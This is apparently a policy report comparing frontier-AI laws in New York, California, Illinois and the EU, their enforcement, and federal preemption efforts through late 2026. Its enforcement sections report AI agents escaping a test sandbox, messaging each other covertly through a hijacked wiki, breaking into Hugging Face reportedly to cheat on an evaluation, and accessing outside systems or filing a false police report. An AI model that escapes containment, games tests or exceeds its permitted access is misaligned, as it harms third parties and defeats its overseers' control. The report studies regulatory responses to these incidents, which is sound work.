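| Whistleblower section | Yes | None | None |
| Theft of model weights | Report if it is evidence of increased risk | Report if it is evidence of increased risk | Report only if it results in death or injury |
| Supervising body | Homeland security division | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

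The June bill's release ban also covered dangerous models that a company kept for its own commercial use, because the bill defined "deploy" to include using a model as well as offering it to others, with exceptions for training, development and evaluation. The bill also required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place against unreasonable risk. Hochul's version dropped both the ban and this duty, along with the attorney general's express power to seek an injunction and to read a safety protocol with almost nothing redacted.

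Legislators counted the reporting deadline as a victory because they kept it at 72 hours when Hochul wanted California's 15 days. Route Fifty and MultiState both treat this as one of the main differences from SB 53. But the deadline matters less than the negotiations made it seem, because the final law applies it to far fewer events. The June bill covered the theft or escape of a model's weights and the critical failure of a company's controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law uses California's narrower definition. If thieves copied the weights of a model that could help build a biological weapon, the June bill would probably have given the developer three days to tell the state. The final law requires no report of such a theft unless someone is hurt.

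The changes narrowed the law in some ways and broadened it in others. Route Fifty notes that a test based on computing costs would have covered start-ups with large investments but little revenue, and foreign companies, such as Chinese developers, that tend to earn less. The revenue test excludes them from the heaviest duties. The final law also leaves out distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, so a distilled model counts only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. But the law gives basic reporting duties to every developer of a frontier model, regardless of spending or revenue, and lowers the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from 100 to more than 50. MultiState concludes that both versions cover the most advanced developers, which is true of today's leaders but less certain for a well-funded newcomer.

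Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists three changes in the amendment: coverage, penalties and a later start. It describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact. That is fair if transparency is what matters, but the summary leaves out the release ban, the duty to install safeguards and the new definition of an incident, which account for most of what the June bill required beyond paperwork. The later start also matters, since the amendment moved the June bill's effective date from March 2026, 90 days after signature, to January 2027.

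The negotiations also added protections to New York's law. The June bill gave the work to existing state bodies and gave no one the power to make rules. The final law added the registration requirement and the new office, which the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents as a key protection beyond California's. It also expressly requires large developers to comply with their frameworks and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk anywhere, while the June bill covered only statements in or about the required documents. The office could use its rulemaking power to restore some of the lost transparency, though perhaps not the ban.

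Trade associations and free-market groups, including NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Business Software Alliance, opposed the bill in an undated letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. They singled out the annual audits in section 1421(4), said that checks before release would burden start-ups most, and objected to holding developers responsible for other people's misuse of their models. They also objected to fines tied to a company's total spending on computing. Those fines appear in neither the "A" print nor the "B" print, so the coalition was probably writing about the bill as first introduced. By June, the legislature had dropped the audit and narrowed developers' responsibility for misuse. This sequence is consistent with successful lobbying, though legislators may have had their own reasons for the changes.

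Evidence that industry influenced the governor's changes comes mostly from the other side in the negotiations. State senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, said that technology and venture capital interests had been "trying to literally write their own AI safety laws". Hochul's choice of SB 53 as her template gives this some support, because Route Fifty reports that California had changed that bill significantly at the request of AI developers. New York Law Journal (2025) describes Hochul as pressing hard for lower fines and calls the resulting stakes "modest", but none of these sources identifies who persuaded her.

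### The European Union: an attempt that failed

The most drastic cut proposed in Europe was not adopted. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for rules that would have legally required developers of all foundation models, the term then used for general-purpose models, to assess and reduce foreseeable risks and involve independent experts in evaluating their models. In November, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that rejected this approach in favour of "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have published model cards describing their models' capabilities and limits. A governance body could have checked the cards, but there would have been no sanctions at first.

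The best-documented influence on France's reversal was Mistral. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to the company, campaigned for lighter rules. The three governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, so that European developers could catch up with American ones.

They lost the main argument in December 2023, when negotiators agreed on legal duties backed by fines, but they still influenced the result. The Act requires only providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks, although the Parliament had wanted that duty to apply to every foundation model developer. Codes also became the usual way of showing compliance.

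| Subject | Earlier text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis of the rules for models | Codes of conduct (three governments, November 2023) | Duties in the AI Act, with a voluntary code as one way to comply |
| Sanctions | None at first (three governments, November 2023) | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who must assess and reduce risks | All foundation model developers (Parliament, June 2023) | Providers of models with systemic risk |
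| Risks that Code signatories must always consider | Six, including large-scale discrimination and automated AI research (first draft of the Code, November 2024) | Four, plus a duty to look for others |

The Code of Practice went through three public drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 before the final version in July. The first draft's list of systemic risks included large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. By the third draft, the compulsory list had shrunk to the four risks that remain, and companies had much more freedom to ignore the rest. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested that this made protection against risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. The final Code did not put discrimination back on the compulsory list, though it kept the duty to look for other risks and the requirement for outside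 evaluation. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

The drafting of the Code narrowed some duties but kept the most burdensome ones. New York and California, by contrast, cut the duties that would have given the state a say over releases. One likely reason for the difference is that the EU drafters were adding detail to a law that already required testing and mitigation. They could argue about how much to demand, but industry could not have removed the underlying duty by defeating the Code.

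### Did the cuts buy passage?

Supporters of the final laws can answer that a weaker law is better than a veto. That was almost certainly the choice in California, where a bill with a release ban failed and a bill without one passed under the same governor. In New York, Hochul's threat left the sponsors with little choice. Bores did not treat the outcome as a defeat, and said the negotiations had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" but "merely a first step".

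This defence explains the legislators' conduct better than the governors'. Majorities in both states had voted for a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk, so the strongest terms did not fail for lack of votes. The two governors would not accept those terms, though both said publicly that the dangers were real. The cuts are therefore weaker evidence against the legislatures' commitment than against that of the executives, who now have to enforce the laws. But legislators can vote for a demanding bill more easily when a governor may well stop it, so their votes may overstate how far they would have gone alone.

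Another defence of the cuts is that the lost terms would not have worked. Some people who favoured regulation also criticised the drafting. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* recounts that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the act "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions". One example may be the June bill's list of possible safety incidents, which included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". AI agents take many steps that no user has specifically requested, and a company would have had to judge which of them were evidence of increased risk. Tightening that clause was reasonable, but it did not require removing the theft of model weights, which is a clear enough event and is included in the EU's Code.

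Courts regularly apply standards of reasonableness to new products, and SB 1047 listed the factors they should weigh in judging "unreasonable risk." Developers still could not be sure in advance what a court would accept, because nobody has much experience applying that standard to AI. The bill also addressed objections to its shutdown requirement, which covered only copies under the developer's control. Companies therefore did not have to shut down copies that other people had already downloaded. The bill also required developers to consider the disruption a shutdown might cause.

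Workability cannot explain the reduction in fines, because a $10 million penalty is no harder to administer than a $1 million one. It also cannot explain the exclusion of contractors from whistleblower protections, because a law that can define an employee who works on catastrophic risk can also define a contractor who does the same job. These cuts eased the burden on companies without making the laws clearer, and the simplest explanation is that they were concessions made to reach agreement.

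The audit requirement is the most instructive cut because Illinois adopted one later, in 2026. Few firms had the skill to audit a frontier developer in 2024 and 2025, which was a real objection to the requirement. The July draft of SB 53 had dealt with that by allowing more than four years to prepare, but the final bill dropped the requirement anyway. It was evidently possible to pass an audit requirement by 2026, but more alarming models had changed the politics by then, and it may not have been possible a year earlier.

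New York's sponsors are now trying to recover what they gave up. In May 2026 Gounardes introduced *S. 10373* (2026) in the New York State Senate. It would require large developers to hire an outside verifier each year to check whether they had followed their frameworks and identify where those frameworks were too vague to assess. From 2029 the verifier would need state accreditation, which Illinois does not require. A matching bill, *A. 11636* (2026), followed in the New York State Assembly in July. Another Senate bill from Gounardes would order the new office to set minimum standards for the frameworks by July 2028. Of the three bills, this one would do the most to replace the lost release ban, because the state could then reject a framework for being too lax.

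## Whether the rules are enforced

By early December 2026, the European Commission had demanded information from AI developers but announced no fines. California's attorney general had sued OpenAI under two older laws, and New York was still hiring staff. Much of this activity followed a series of incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, got into other organisations' computer systems. The most serious incident was the kind that supporters of the laws had warned about, but no American state law required OpenAI to report it.

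### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, and had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did it to cheat on the test. The OECD incident database entry, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dates the attack to 11–13 July.

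OpenAI did not notice the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems for days. Hugging Face contained it, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Reporting deadlines generally run from when a company learns what happened. OpenAI knew by 21 July at the latest, so counting from that date gives the latest possible deadline under each law.

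Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Breaking into another company's production systems fits that description. But the Act may not apply to testing. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper from the think tank cep, points out that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. On cep's reading, the reporting duty did not clearly cover an internal evaluation of an unreleased model.

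The opposing argument is that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* concludes that OpenAI therefore had a duty to secure the model and report serious incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also considers this incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. This seems the better view of the July case, but it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol happening to be involved. If OpenAI had used only the research model, the exclusion would have been a much stronger defence, and developers normally test their most capable models before releasing them.

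OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office anyway, so nobody had to settle the question. It may not have done so promptly. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. Benifei does not work for the Commission, though, so officials there may have known before he did.

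California's law was also in force, but the state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's text supports that conclusion. Nobody died or was physically injured, so the clauses on loss of control and on access to model weights did not apply. The damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls and the test was designed to measure hacking skill rather than to elicit deception. But that clause applies only if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, and escaping from a badly sealed test environment may not count as deception.

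New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would not have required a report even if they had been in force. The two stronger bills that governors rejected, SB 1047 and New York's June 2025 bill, probably would have. Both counted autonomous behaviour that no user had requested if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI had asked its agents to solve a test, not to attack a real company. But it could still have argued that a break-in of this size did not make mass casualties or hundreds of millions of dollars in damage more likely.

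| Law or bill | Did it require a report? | Recipient | Latest deadline, counting from 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Probably, because a released model took part | AI Office | 26 July |
| California, SB 53 | No, according to the state | Office of Emergency Services | 5 August, if the definition had applied |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | No. Not in force, and same definition as California's | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 24 July, if it had applied |
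| Illinois, SB 315 | No. Not in force, and same definition as California's | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 24 July, if it had applied |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably, if it had become law | Attorney general | 24 July |
| New York, June 2025 bill (replaced) | Probably, if it had stayed in its original form | Attorney general and homeland security division | 24 July |

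Senator Wiener thinks Newsom made a mistake in rejecting SB 1047 and signing the narrower SB 53, Pho reports. Newsom had promoted SB 53 as cutting-edge. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The request makes the existing definition harder to defend as good enough, though it is not an admission that the company broke any rule.

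A defender of the narrower law could answer that SB 1047 would not have prevented the attack. Its ban covered release and commercial use, not internal tests, and a report due within 72 hours would have arrived after the attack was over. The earlier warning signs support Wiener's side better. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), investigators found that OpenAI staff had seen unusual communication between agents during tests in May and had let training continue. A broader duty might have alerted the state to that behaviour two months before the hack, but only if OpenAI had recognised it as evidence of serious risk.

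### The European Commission's first requests

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan. That is a small team to check every leading developer's work. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models.

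Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That date is consistent with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, which quotes the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Huxiu reports that Virkkunen confirmed the requests on 29 August, but Euractiv had published her confirmation three days earlier.

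It is harder to establish who received the requests. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules, and a smaller group of developers received questions about safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider had received the safety questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier also indicated that the requests went mainly to companies not yet talking informally to the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic were in informal talks with the office.

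Huxiu nevertheless lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the August recipients, while noting that the Commission had published no full list. Better evidence came in October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Both companies had first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The accounts are consistent if the Office wrote to other companies in August and to these two later. The Commission has not named any recipient, but OpenAI and Anthropic had very probably received formal requests by mid-October. There is no good evidence that they were among the August recipients.

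The safety questions covered some of the most demanding parts of the European rules. Officials asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. In October Virkkunen added that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. A company that does not answer can receive a further request and, if it still does not reply, a fine. It can also be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer.

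According to Euronews, the October requests were part of an investigation into both companies. OpenAI's case concerned Hugging Face, and Anthropic's concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers either incident, because both happened during testing. If the research exclusion applies, the Commission might be able to ask about the incidents but not punish the companies for them.

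### Incidents that companies did and did not report

The AI Office learned about other incidents unevenly. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in Austria and used it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI publicly confirmed this on 5 September, and two days later Regnier confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. He would not say when it had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. He said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take.

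Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* contradicted this on 18 September, stating that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier's on-the-record statement is the stronger evidence, and it indicates that a report existed by 7 September. Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI had failed to report the incident at the time, but the article does not explain the discrepancy. A report made months after the incident, and weeks after managers had learned of it, would be hard to reconcile with the Act's phrase "without undue delay".

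In a clearer case, independent researchers disclosed on 11 September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. If OpenAI is right, this may not have been a serious incident. The Act does not say precisely how severe an incident must be to qualify, and Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads the reporting duty narrowly.

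Outsiders found both the Hugging Face attack and the RubyGems activity. A reporting rule can't help officials much if the company doesn't know what its agents have done. The requests about monitoring and secure test environments may therefore matter more than stricter deadlines.

On the day the RubyGems findings appeared, Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that officials had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents. Recalling a product from European customers would cost a developer a lot of money, but it would not stop the developer from testing an unreleased model in California, which is how the Hugging Face attack began.

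| Power under the AI Act | Public record of its use, to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information (Article 91) | Used since 24 August |
| Evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92) | None |
| Request risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Mentioned as a possibility on 11 September |
| Impose fines (Article 101) | None |

By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was directly testing two frontier models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but a different body enforces the AI Act.

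Four months without a fine is not enough to call the Act symbolic. The Commission used its first power within three weeks of receiving it, though this was its least demanding power, and a case against a large company has to hold up in court. It would be more worrying if the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic ended without a public finding on either the companies' conduct or the law's scope.

### California's first year under SB 53

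SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its most visible result is a set of published documents. In May, OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework, which commits the company to assessing each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each danger, OpenAI is supposed to assign the model a tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards that apply.

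In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. It argued that OpenAI had not published tiers for any major model released since May, including the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The models' technical reports had no sections matching the four categories, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied.

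OpenAI had published risk assessments, but under its older Preparedness Framework. Under that framework, it rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. The company called the older framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer one explained how its practices matched legal requirements. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no category for loss of control, the danger at issue in the summer's incidents.

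The accusation looks serious on the published evidence. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. If it assigned them privately, the question is whether its published summaries were complete enough. Only OpenAI and state investigators with access to its records can know which happened. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so three violations would cost the company at most $3 million.

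The case also shows a practical problem with making companies write their own rules. A developer can keep one framework for regulators and use another for its safety work. The attorney general can enforce the first, but unless the two match, the public may learn little about how the company makes decisions.

There is even less evidence about incident reports. Until Cal OES publishes its first annual summary, due from January 2027, outsiders can't tell how many reports it has received, if any. The summary will be anonymised, so it may still be difficult to check whether the companies involved in the known incidents reported anything.

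California has been building capacity to enforce its AI laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help, according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Cal OES has recruited Michael Chen, who co-wrote Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*. According to that report, the state still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. By early December, nobody had announced a penalty case under SB 53.

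### The attorney general's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. According to the complaint, the company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

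Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered subpoenas with a small amount of public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The court has yet to rule on these allegations. By issuing subpoenas, his office went well beyond reading published frameworks.

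The complaint's heading names California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms or endangers the community at large. Both existed long before any law on frontier AI. The heading does not name SB 53, and Bonta did not make it a separate ground for the suit. SB 53 could still come into the case, because claims under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on breaches of other statutes.

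The most likely explanation is that SB 53 fits the facts badly because it does not directly require safe testing. Bonta is also asking for an injunction and for abatement (an order to remove the danger), and SB 53 provides for neither.

Still, part of the complaint resembles a case under SB 53, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. He may have left SB 53 out because the policies in question were not part of the published framework, because he could not yet prove a link to catastrophic risk, or because the older laws let him ask the court for more. The California Attorney General's press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), focuses on the danger of OpenAI's experiments to the public and does not explain why he left it out.

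The suit is good evidence that California's attorney general is willing to confront one of the state's most powerful companies over loss of control. It is much weaker evidence for SB 53, because he could have brought the same claims without it. A sceptic could also say that suing OpenAI after months of alarming headlines carried little political risk. But the case will need years of work and expert staff, so it is a more expensive commitment than a press conference or a published guideline.

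Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the Unfair Competition Law, since private groups cannot seek penalties under SB 53. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists further incidents involving agents:

- an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library
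- unauthorised access to an Australian government health database
- a false report to the Philadelphia police
- getting around a paywall to reach the state of Georgia's vote counts

The plaintiffs say companies were investigating thousands of such events. Their descriptions of these four include no physical injury or damage on the scale of a catastrophe, so SB 53 would probably not have required companies to report any of them unless the agents had also deceived their developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk. The law's definition therefore misses a type of incident that happened repeatedly in the law's first year.

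### New York and Illinois before January 2027

New York could not enforce its law in 2026, but it was staffing DIGIT, its new oversight office. On 21 September Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office will report on frontier models every year and recommend changes to the law.

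DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from her office's economic justice division, will lead it, and hiring was under way, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. James's office had already publicised a portal for technology workers to report dangerous AI development.

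DIGIT will handle registration and incident reports, and James's unit will pursue violations. New York has created both bodies before the law takes effect, which suggests that the state intends to enforce it. But it is starting late, because its specialist regulator had one announced full-time employee three months before companies' duties were due to begin.

States may learn more by pooling the reports they receive. Narayan proposes that New York share confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would not need new legislation. This would especially help a small office, since California and Illinois will receive many of the same documents. It would not cover incidents that companies have no duty to report.

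Illinois, whose law takes effect on the same day as New York's, has no enforcement record to examine yet.

### What companies changed

The laws have clearly changed some company behaviour. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements, and it filed incident reports with the AI Office that no American state would have received. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the Commission documents before any formal request, knowing it could demand them. The Commission found those documents insufficient, but regulators now have information they might not have had in 2023.

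The largest change followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI halted development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks, increased security and monitored its agents more strictly, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). No regulator ordered the pause, and none of the laws required one. The attack was embarrassing and had drawn in the FBI, which is enough to explain OpenAI's response.

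The clearest sign that pressure from regulators may have mattered came in September. Early that month the Commission warned developers to take incident reporting seriously, and on 16 September OpenAI disclosed more cases of agents behaving unexpectedly and announced an internal system for reporting them faster. But OpenAI was also under pressure from journalists, worried employees and the researchers who had just exposed the RubyGems activity. The weekend before the disclosure, leading developers had agreed to strengthen their safety work after Anthropic's chief executive called for coordination. The Commission was then asking them about planned changes to how they align and control their models, which gives it a way to check whether they follow through.

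## Whether the rules have survived attempts to delay or override them

No attempt to repeal, suspend or override the four frontier laws had succeeded by early December 2026, though opponents had tried in Congress, by presidential order and in Brussels. How much this shows depends on what the opponents wanted in place of the laws. A federal law that overrode the state duties would make SB 53 unenforceable in any case, but it would suggest shallow political commitment if it replaced them with nothing and the opposite if it imposed the same duties nationwide.

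### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. He and Senator Marsha Blackburn later agreed to shorten it to five years and add exemptions meant to protect state laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

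The moratorium would simply have erased state duties. Charlie Bullock of LawAI writes that it would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing".

The lopsided vote against the moratorium is weaker evidence of support for frontier AI laws than it looks, because no state had enacted one yet. The senators and governors who fought the moratorium mostly talked about children, consumers, musicians and the right of states to govern themselves. Many senators also voted after the compromise had collapsed, when there was little to gain from defending the provision. The vote showed that Congress would not stop states from regulating AI without offering something in return, but not how many senators worried about catastrophic risk. It also left states free to legislate, and Senator Wiener added the transparency duties to SB 53 that same month.

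Republican leaders tried again in the autumn to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that they gave up. Some Republicans had wanted exceptions for state laws that protect children or prevent fraud. A compromise with those exceptions could have spared the most popular state laws but not the frontier laws, so the failure to reach one may have helped the frontier laws.

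### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump then acted alone, issuing an order on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. The department had to flag laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. That instruction could apply to the frontier laws because they consist largely of disclosure requirements.

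An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal rule. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and it has contested every federal preemption effort since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

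The task force appears not to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, published in October 2026, treats Colorado as the test case, but Colorado's law deals mainly with discrimination by automated systems rather than frontier AI.

The frontier laws may have been left alone because the main legal argument against them is difficult to make. The order suggests that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. It refused to strike down a state law just because it changes how companies behave elsewhere. A free-speech challenge might do better. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define hate speech and similar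 content. A developer could argue that having to publish a safety framework also forces it to state opinions on a disputed subject, though a list of tests and results looks more like the factual disclosures that courts usually accept.

The frontier laws have therefore survived the order without states having to defend them in court. The better evidence of commitment is that two states then enacted laws even though they risked a lawsuit and the loss of federal money. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following July.

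Federal pressure may have worked better on bills that had not yet passed. Axios reported that in February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators it opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, that would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans. The bill did not pass that session. Counting only enacted laws misses such cases and overestimates how well the states have resisted.

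### The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026

The next federal proposal offered something in exchange for preemption. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Bullock recounts that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a preemption bill. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her.

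The draft would have created federal rules on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and outside verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Large developers would have had to follow their published frameworks or risk penalties of up to $1 million a day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed safety institute, would have run the system. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explains that the draft authorised $100 million a year for the center, compared with the $15 million it was receiving, and let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules.

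In return, states would have been unable for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI.

People disagreed about whether the draft would override the frontier laws. Trahan's office wrote that it would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and listed as preempted only a California law on training data summaries and part of another on watermarks. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the language could preempt all three laws, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the draft would not override them.

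The law firm's reading is more convincing, because a duty to describe how a company tests a model and protects its weights regulates development in the ordinary sense of the word. The draft would therefore have replaced the state laws with a national law that kept most of their substance. Developers would have gained little freedom, and for three years the states would have lost the right to demand more.

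Critics objected mainly to that loss. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing minimum for state laws into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but objected that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance, because the preemption clause covered so many other laws. Unlike the moratorium's backers, these critics supported duties on frontier developers.

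### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced a shorter bill with a narrower preemption clause. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect children from harmful AI systems, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers.

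Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft but supports the new one. A release from Trahan's office, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, credits the change to the narrower clause. But the revision helped other state laws more than the frontier laws. The three areas that remain in the clause are the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three statutes as targets. The July bill also drops the three-year limit, which would make its bar permanent. For frontier rules, it is therefore a greater threat to state power than the June draft.

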